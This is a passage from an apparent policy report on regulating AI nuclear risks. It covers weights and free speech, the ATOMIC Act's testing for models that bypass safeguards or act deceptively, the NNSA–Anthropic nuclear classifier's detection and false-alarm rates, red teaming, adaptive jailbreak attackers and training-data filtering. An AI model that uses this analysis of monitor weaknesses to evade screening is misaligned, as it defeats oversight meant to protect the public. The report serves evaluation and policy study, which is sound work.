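Mark and Scher think model weights are probably not protected as speech. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a programmer challenged the requirement that he get a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court treated the program as speech, but on appeal the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code because nobody uses trillions of parameters to express an idea to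 another person. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the law is unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

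The born secret argument makes the comparison with object code harder to defend, because the government would have to argue that a model's weights are information under the Atomic Energy Act but function as a machine under the First Amendment. One file can be both, but the more readily a model produces a readable secret, the more it resembles a document.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people generate with a model as the user's speech, since the model itself probably has no speech rights. People also have a right to receive information, and the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda on that basis. A company ordered to withhold answers to nuclear questions could therefore raise a serious constitutional objection.

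Such an order would be a prior restraint, as in the *Progressive* case. Under the Pentagon Papers decision of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher, writing mainly about whether Congress could classify AI research, think the government can meet this test more easily for nuclear weapons because it can prove what a bomb does. It must still connect that destruction to the publication it wants to stop, which is hard when the facts are already in libraries, even if the model explains them better. A criminal prosecution after the model has answered would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but the First Amendment would still apply.

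A licensing system might fare better. According to Mark and Scher, courts accept licensing that restricts speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify any refusal. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models. If so, the Department of Energy would have trouble using the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to control general-purpose models as a class.

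A license condition about nuclear answers would single out a topic, so a court would probably require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government can meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it stop an organization from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group planned an imminent attack on the United States. Nuclear terrorism is surely as compelling a concern. But *Holder* was about help to named groups, whereas a limit on a chatbot affects every user. A narrow ban on weapon-design details would have a reasonable chance in court, but a ban on answers about reactor engineering would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored, because the government has been publishing that material since the 1950s.

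Courts have been less receptive to free-speech claims when software is exported for its function. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer who was charged with unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software and argued that code is speech. A federal court in Arizona let the indictment stand in 2008.

### State AI laws

Zhang and Henderson warn that the Act may displace state laws on the nuclear risks of AI. Federal law can take over an entire field, and they think the Act may have done so because it lacks a savings clause, a provision that keeps other laws in force. The Act does have a similar provision in section 2279 of the U.S. Code, under which the offenses involving Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Congress may have meant only other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act, but the wording is not limited to them, which weakens the argument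 that the Act displaces state laws.

Their main example, California's SB 1047, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms from nuclear and other weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The following year, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which relies on published safety plans and reports of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack. A duty to report such incidents interferes much less with federal secrecy than liability for what a model reveals would.

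Congress may displace these laws more directly. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would override SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's text, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has an exclusion for information available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The Atomic Energy Act has no equivalent, so an answer covered by the bill's exclusion could still be Restricted Data.

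### Testing under the ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced another bill, H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on July 27, 2026. It would have the NNSA set up a program to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. Researchers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets. Jacobs's office says in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) that the program would last seven years and that the Department would report to Congress within the first year on whether further legislation was needed.

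Deseret News (2026) lists several kinds of "AI nuclear incident" that the bill defines. One is "the generation of restricted data", and another is the generation of information or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop or acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. An output can be one kind of incident without being the other. For example, a model might produce a classified detail that would help nobody build anything, or give useful help made up entirely of declassified facts. Only people with access to the classification guides could reliably recognize the first kind of incident.

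The definition also assumes that a program can generate Restricted Data, as Zhang and Henderson argue. If Congress enacted it, a court might take it as some evidence that lawmakers read the older Act that way. But an incident in a testing program is not a crime, and the definition does not specify who, if anyone, has communicated the data.

Accounts of the bill differ on which companies it covers. Jacobs's office gives only one threshold, at least $2 billion invested in AI development over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could qualify through either that investment or an enormous amount of computing power, and that the bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The accounts may differ because the investment figure determines which companies take part and the computing figure determines which of their models the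 laboratories test.

On both accounts, the program is for the largest developers. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that testing them would in effect also test smaller companies, since many smaller models are trained on larger models' answers. This is doubtful for safeguards, because a small developer can copy much of a large model's ability without its classifier and then publish the weights.

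The accounts also differ on timing. Deseret News describes tests before a model reaches the public, but Rep. Sara Jacobs's office mentions no such requirement, and Caprio described the program as research, "not putting guardrails on it". According to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*, a much stricter Senate bill from September 2025 would create a similar testing program and prohibit companies from deploying a model unless they comply. If the ATOMIC Act contained such a ban, its sponsors would presumably have announced it, so the act probably provides for some testing before release without making release depend on the result.

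The bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Controlling the whole model

The government can act quickly when it doesn't try to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. On June 12, 2026, after months of concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos line, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included foreign employees of American companies and cybersecurity defenders in partner countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day.

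Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

This was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as extending technology-transfer laws to cover merely using a model. The legal basis was shaky. A Biden administration rule had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, so the list no longer had an obvious entry for them. An essay in the Harvard Law Review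 adds that a model's outputs do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

Such an order is more practical for the government than the Atomic Energy Act. Officials did not have to identify a secret, show what Anthropic knew about it or risk confirming it in court. But they cut off every lawful use of both models along with the dangerous ones. A similar order issued over nuclear risks would block a student's questions about reactor cooling to prevent a few answers about weapons. It would also come too late for a model whose weights were already public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

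The episode also changed how developers viewed a supposedly voluntary framework, called for in a June executive order, under which companies could give the government early access to their most advanced models. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic effectively turned this into a licensing system. The administration still had not published the framework when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions* that October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a company could share them with foreign governments. Mark and Scher say a lawful licensing system needs clear standards, which an unpublished framework would have difficulty providing.

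## How do AI developers screen nuclear questions, and how well does it work?

The ATOMIC Act would give the NNSA a formal program for testing AI models, but the agency has been testing Anthropic's models by agreement since April 2024. That work led to Anthropic's nuclear classifier. In 2025 Anthropic published the classifier's test results and explained how the company and the NNSA had built it without showing each other their most sensitive material.

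### How the NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

NNSA staff first red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to make it give dangerous answers to find its weaknesses. They then tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

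The secure environment probably mattered because the testers' questions could reveal classified information. An expert who knows a secret can recognize a correct answer, but may give away part of the secret by asking about it. On an ordinary chat service, those questions would end up on the company's servers, whereas a secure environment lets testers ask about a classified subject directly.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. The Department of Energy's "no comment" policy suggests one reason. If officials announced that a model had answered a weapons question correctly, they would reveal that the secret could be extracted from it. They could not safely announce only the good results either, because readers would assume that a model had failed if officials said nothing about it.

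After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that, according to Anthropic, distinguish possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company's staff, but neither organization has published it.

The indicators let Anthropic draw on some of the government's expertise without access to its classification guides. Reviewers use those guides to decide whether a fact is secret, regardless of who is asking, but the indicators apply to a whole conversation, so the same fact could appear in a harmless conversation and a worrying one.

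Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Such a classifier usually scores each conversation and flags those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones, so any published pair of detection and false-alarm rates applies to only one threshold.

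The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

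This was a sensible way around the secrecy problem, but the NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and the test. A high score is therefore evidence that the classifier learned what the agency's experts had in mind, and much weaker evidence that the indicators cover everything people in a real weapons program might ask. Repeating the cycle may also have inflated the scores, if Anthropic adjusted the classifier to the same prompts it later reported on. The company calls the results preliminary and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts.

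### What the test figures imply

In Anthropic's test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and labeled the other 5.2 percent benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the missed prompts as harmless conversations labeled harmful, then corrected the error.

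Anthropic did not report how many of the prompts were harmful, but the percentages imply an answer. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. If h is the harmful share of the test set, then:

0.052 × h = 0.038

This makes h, the harmful share of the prompts, about 0.73, or between 0.71 and 0.75 allowing for rounding. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

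No errors on roughly 80 benign prompts is a good result from a small sample. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on 80 benign prompts is (1 − f)⁸⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when f is about 3.7 percent, so the test rules out higher rates with 95 percent confidence. It can't reliably rule out lower ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of benign prompts would still get a perfect score about one time in eleven. A test with no errors on 400 benign prompts would lower the limit to about 0.75 percent.

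Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to support such a broad conclusion, because even a very low false-positive rate matters when harmful conversations are rare.

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them at the detection rate in the test. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise at different false-positive rates. These figures are inferred from the published percentages and an invented number of harmful conversations, and Anthropic has not reported them.

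| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |

The test is consistent with all four rates. At the lowest rate, a small team could read every flagged conversation, but at the highest, reviewers would read hundreds of harmless conversations for each harmful one. Many of the harmless ones would presumably come from students and engineers.

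The bottom row is an upper limit, and the real rate is probably well below it. The rate over all of Claude's traffic should be lower still, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear subjects and a classifier should rarely mistake these for weapons questions. However, the calculation depends on the benign test prompts being a fair sample of real ones. If Anthropic generated many of them from a few examples, they probably resembled one another, so the 80 prompts provide less evidence than 80 varied ones would.

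The 96 percent accuracy figure, which most news coverage led with, is the least informative of the three because it depends on a test set in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In the hypothetical million conversations, a program that labeled everything benign would be 99.99 percent accurate but miss every harmful conversation. A classifier with the 3.7 percent false-positive rate would be about 96 percent accurate, the same as in Anthropic's test, even though 389 of every 390 flags would be wrong.

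Whether the detection rate is high enough also depends on how Anthropic uses the classifier. If someone holds ten harmful conversations and each has an independent 5.2 percent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41 percent. The classifier would therefore be unreliable if Anthropic used it alone to block answers. But it would almost certainly flag at least one of the ten, which may be enough for a reviewer to notice the account. That estimate is generous because it assumes independence, and whatever causes the classifier to miss one conversation may cause it to miss the next.

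In 2025 Anthropic ran the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic and did not say how much. If it covered 10 percent of conversations, the chance of flagging at least one of the ten would fall to about 63 percent.

When the classifier misses a conversation, the model may still decline the question or not know the answer. The 94.8 percent figure therefore describes only the classifier, not the share of harmful requests that Anthropic stops or the share of dangerous answers it prevents.

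Fixed prompts also can't show how a classifier performs against someone who keeps adjusting their questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. Anthropic has published no comparable result for its nuclear classifier.

### How the classifier did on real conversations

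Anthropic found that real conversations were more varied and surprising than its test prompts. After it deployed the classifier, events in the Middle East drew public attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic did not report the rate of such false positives in real traffic.

These false alarms probably also came in bursts. The calculation above assumed a constant rate, but many more people ask about enrichment and warheads when a nuclear crisis is in the news. A review team that can handle an ordinary week's flags might fall behind during a crisis, when governments would especially want to know about a real attempt.

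Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One question about warheads may look suspicious by itself but ordinary beside dozens of others about the same news story. If this step dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept every correct flag, reviewers in the table's worst case would see about 465 conversations, one in five of them harmful. These rates are only illustrative, because Anthropic gave no figure for how often the step is right or how often it wrongly clears a harmful conversation.

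Reviewing conversations in groups takes time, so this step is better suited to investigating accounts than to stopping an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic described the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse and as an experimental addition that monitored traffic, but did not say that a flag blocks the reply. If a flag only leads to a review, a student whose homework question is wrongly flagged loses some privacy but still gets an answer. A false alarm would harm the student more if Anthropic used the same classifier to refuse questions.

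Anthropic also described an unplanned test in which some of its red teamers, who did not know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine work. The classifier correctly flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the red teamers had not seen the NNSA's examples or helped to build the classifier. But the company did not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. Because they did not know about the classifier, the red teamers also had no reason to disguise their prompts from it.

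There is little public evidence of the classifier catching an outsider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt, which would fit Anthropic's earlier remark that nuclear conversations are rare. Alternatively, the classifier may have missed attempts, or the company may have reported them privately to the government. Anthropic published only its most notable and novel cases, so we can infer little about how well the screening works from the absence of a nuclear one.

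### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the classifier may not be protecting any secrets. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, made the argument in a 2025 WIRED article. According to the institute's summary, a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb both a magic trick and "security theater".

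The objection is right that the published evidence has a gap. Anthropic's figures measure how well a program sorts conversations, but they do not show that Claude could have given a dangerous answer to any of the harmful ones. The program could score the same 94.8 percent even if Claude could not produce useful information, and then the screening would make the public no safer. The NNSA's red teaming might have settled whether Claude could give dangerous answers, but its results are secret.

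However, the objection is less convincing as an argument that the classifier is useless, because it assumes that danger comes only from secrets in the training data. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment apparently produced a credible weapon design without access to any secrets. The experiment by Treutlein and colleagues shows that a model's answers can go beyond facts that somebody wrote down, but it did not involve weapons, so it does not prove that Claude can work out a nuclear secret.

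Developers also can't rule out secrets in their training data, because some text on the web may still be classified and they have no official list to check it against.

Anthropic argues for the classifier on the grounds that the same physics applies to reactors and weapons, and that developers need to keep watching as models become more capable. This makes the classifier a precaution against what later models may be able to do, so the argument does not depend on leaked secrets. That is reasonable for a safeguard that mainly monitors, since it affects most users little. It would be harder to defend if Anthropic began refusing ordinary engineering questions because of a danger it had not shown.

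The classifier can also be useful when the model can't provide dangerous information. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot how to make weapons material has revealed an intention, and an investigator might want to know about that person even if every answer was wrong. But this benefit depends on the rate of false alarms, because a flag is very weak evidence of intent if only one in 390 is correct.

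The most useful response to Khlaaf would be evidence about the model itself. The NNSA could, for example, let independent experts with clearances read its findings and state publicly whether the model gave meaningful help beyond what a trained person could find in a library. They could do this without naming a subject or quoting an answer. Confirming that the model had given such help would still reveal something, so the agency might allow the statement only after Anthropic had fixed the problem.

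### Nuclear risk in company safety frameworks

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies issued or revised theirs between April and September 2025. The institute also included the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but listed no framework for them.

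The Institute compared these frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Companies that sign the code agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk they identify. For nuclear risk, a threshold might specify how much a model would have to help a person with limited training before the company added safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do not set such a threshold for nuclear risk.

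The version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the same thresholds. That month the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping anyone develop such weapons, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education do so. Anthropic later explained that biological weapons, which it judged to have the most serious potential consequences, had been a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards. Although the protections formally covered nuclear weapons, they were not evidence that Anthropic had found a nuclear danger.

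As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for nuclear weapons. Its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A separate threshold covers models that automate the work of top research teams. The policy lists energy and weapons development as examples of sensitive fields under this threshold, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

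Anthropic still addresses radiological and nuclear threats in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and which sorts models into tiers by capability. Somewhat oddly, its separate, voluntary policy on catastrophic risks sets no threshold for nuclear weapons. The company may consider a nuclear catastrophe less likely because a weapon needs material that no chatbot can supply. That would be a defensible reason, but the policy does not give it.

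The difference also appears in published test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), issued in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports chemical and biological tests in detail. Outside experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. In two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Readers can see what the company measured and why it added safeguards, even if they disagree with the tests or the thresholds.

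The card's table of contents lists no equivalent evaluation for nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses outside evaluators under its compliance framework and considers their findings in its decisions, so someone may have tested the model for nuclear risk without the results appearing in the card. The NNSA was still evaluating Anthropic's models when the company announced the classifier.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. A university virologist can often write and grade a test on viruses, but someone testing for nuclear weapons secrets needs a clearance and may not reveal which answers were right. Anthropic was able to publish figures for its classifier because they measure how it labels conversations, not whether any answer was correct. Still, secrecy doesn't prevent a company from naming a threshold or confirming that the NNSA tested a particular model before release.

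OpenAI appears to give nuclear weapons similarly little attention. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says the company published its framework well before models approached dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, a list that omits nuclear weapons. The fixed set of prompts OpenAI used to try to defeat GPT-6 Astra's safeguards covered biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. A model that resists those attacks may well resist similar ones on nuclear subjects, because refusal training is partly general, but this is an assumption that a specific nuclear test could check.

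OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. For nuclear questions, this could let most people ask about enrichment freely while flagged users got more limited answers. A false alarm would also do more harm than in Anthropic's monitoring system, because a wrongly flagged engineer would get less help.

General safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

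Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its nuclear classifier. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. No other developer is publicly known to have adopted it.

The classifier's value comes from the risk indicators and from experts who can check its labels, and both are probably harder to obtain than a copy of the program. Anthropic's proposal assumes that each developer will also work with the NNSA. A large American company could probably arrange that, but a foreign company or a small open-source group would have much more difficulty. Without the NNSA's help, it would have to write its own indicators and guess whether they were right.

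## Can scattered public knowledge be kept out of a model?

Training-data filtering shapes what a model learns, so unlike a conversation classifier, it still has an effect after the developer publishes the weights. Researchers have tested it mainly on biology and medicine, with fairly good results. Nuclear engineering is probably harder to remove, because much of it is ordinary physics and engineering and many of the relevant documents look harmless on their own.

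### Building and testing a filter

The developer first decides what the model should not know, then builds a filter to find it in the training data. The simplest filter is a list of words. A small classifier is more flexible because it learns from labeled examples of harmful and harmless text how to score new documents. The developer scores the whole training collection, removes every document above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

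To measure the effect of filtering, researchers train a second model on unfiltered data and give both models the same tests of the removed subject and of general ability. They also need to test neighboring subjects, because an overly broad filter is likely to harm those first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which compares ways of removing biology knowledge, tests medicine, chemistry and environmental science separately from history and geography.

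In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They had no labeled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. A large model with written instructions on what to flag scored best on these synthetic documents, but running it over the entire training collection required too much computation. A much smaller classifier scored almost as well (0.94 against 0.96, where 1 is perfect).

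The ranking did not hold on real training data. A filter that used the large model as a second step slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions. The researchers suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

With the small classifier alone, the score on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

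(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on tests of general knowledge, prose, code, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. The result is modest because even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing. Chen and colleagues reported one combined score for harmful knowledge, with no separate score for nuclear weapons. The harmless questions closest to the removed material covered chemistry and biology, so the experiment does not show whether the filter damaged the model's knowledge of reactors.

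*Deep Ignorance* covers a single subject in more depth. Its researchers tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, using a public set of relatively harmless questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. They took a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the two-stage version, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. More than 90 percent of documents were not flagged and needed no review, so filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

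The strictest version dropped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main training documents and 9.4 percent of a smaller, more specialized set used at the end of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general ability did not noticeably fall.

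The researchers then retrained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

The team suggests that filtering works for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They do not expect filtering to work as well for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text. If they are right, filtering suits a specialized laboratory finding better than reactor engineering, which many textbooks explain and which shares methods with other industries.

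### What experiments in 2026 found

Several newer experiments measure how well a model predicts text on the removed subject, then convert the result into computing power. Suppose training an ordinary model takes an amount of computing C, and the same model had already reached the filtered model's level after a smaller amount C′. The ratio between them shows how much of the subject the filtered model picked up anyway:

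r = C′ / C

A ratio of 1 means the filter had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means it removed almost everything the model would have learned from the subject's documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content while trying to keep biology. In their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), removing whole documents cut the ratio to about 1/30, and removing only the medical words and phrases within documents cut it to below 1/7,000. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which matters because developers want to use it on much larger models.

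Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested removing nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp from models with 800 million parameters. Their method stores each subject in a separate part of the model that a developer can switch off, and they compared it with filtering the training data. When only half the training data had labels, the filter let the unlabeled documents through, and the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85. A filter that misses half the documents on a subject may therefore leave most of the knowledge in place. The switchable parts did better, with a ratio of 0.60.

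This experiment is the closest of these to the nuclear case, but its published averages combine nuclear physics with the other three subjects. It also tested how well models predicted text, not whether they could solve an engineering problem. A model could lose much of its nuclear physics and still retain information about pumps and heat.

Retraining gave less encouraging results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest model needed retraining on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. When Glarou and Jaggi added a training step at regular intervals that pushed the model away from predicting the removed text, the amount needed rose to about 2.1 million tokens.

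The one-book result and *Deep Ignorance* used different tests, which may be why they seem to conflict. A model can get better at predicting medical papers, the one-book test, partly by learning how they are written, but answering questions, the *Deep Ignorance* test, requires the facts. The *Deep Ignorance* test is probably closer to what a developer cares about, though both are proxies for dangerous ability.

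*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Retraining even the largest model on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80 in computing costs.

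None of these results establishes that filtering would work for nuclear engineering. Medicine and virology have distinctive vocabularies, and even there filtering reduced performance on neighboring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, a measure of error rose by 1.27 on medical questions and by only 0.03 on general ones, but it also rose by 0.44 on biology questions, which the filtering was not meant to affect. Reactor engineering overlaps with mechanical engineering, materials science and the operation of any large power station. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

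There is also little public evidence from commercial models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for personal data and explicit content, but defers detection tailored to individual harms to future training. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

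### Facts that no document states

Under classification law, public facts can become sensitive when someone compiles them. A filter that scores one document at a time doesn't account for this effect, even though the model trains on all the documents that pass.

The 2024 experiment *Connecting the Dots* was an early test of whether a model can work out a fact from scattered evidence. It trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per unnamed city, giving slightly inaccurate distances to other cities. Those cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby city would give away the answer. The model named the right city 56 percent of the time. It did much worse when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and not allowed to reason step by step. The model had apparently combined the evidence during training, without any visible reasoning.

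Another of their tests used coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time, so no single training example revealed much about the coin. The models were poor at stating the exact figure, but the researchers could still use the models' probabilities to identify which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

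The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but this may not be true of current models. A more lasting limitation is that they trained the models on thousands of statements written for the experiment. Ordinary training data contains far more irrelevant material, which could make such inferences harder, though its variety might make them easier.

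Later experiments found that models learned other things their training data never stated. For example, training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave in general as though it lived in that century, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes work in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data supported than from sources it contradicted. A model that can do this is partly checking its sources, as a human compiler would have to do. But none of these experiments involved deriving a technical secret.

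Studies of unlearning, which tries to remove facts from a trained model, have found a similar problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of removing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still contains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give this idea a precise form. They treat a model's knowledge as a network of facts and look for every chain of facts that leads to the one they want to remove. If u(t) is the model's confidence in a fact t, a chain P is only as strong as its weakest fact:

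C(P) = min u(t), for all t in P

To remove a target fact, they require the model's confidence in it, and C(P) for every chain they consider, to fall below the same threshold. This means removing at least one fact from each chain as well. Since removing facts makes the model less useful, they look for the set that breaks every chain with the least loss of usefulness.

Researchers used the Harry Potter novels to test whether a model can infer facts that have been removed from it. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that they have the same parents. In models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, removing only the target facts left them recoverable in this way. Removing supporting facts as well made the models forget much more thoroughly.

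Few people need a model to know a detail about the Weasley family, but in nuclear engineering many of the supporting facts would be standard physics or engineering that students and operators need. The method also starts from a known target, so a developer trying to block an unknown conclusion would not know where to begin. Even with a known target, it may overlook some of the chains of facts that lead there.

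### Search, supplied documents and basic science

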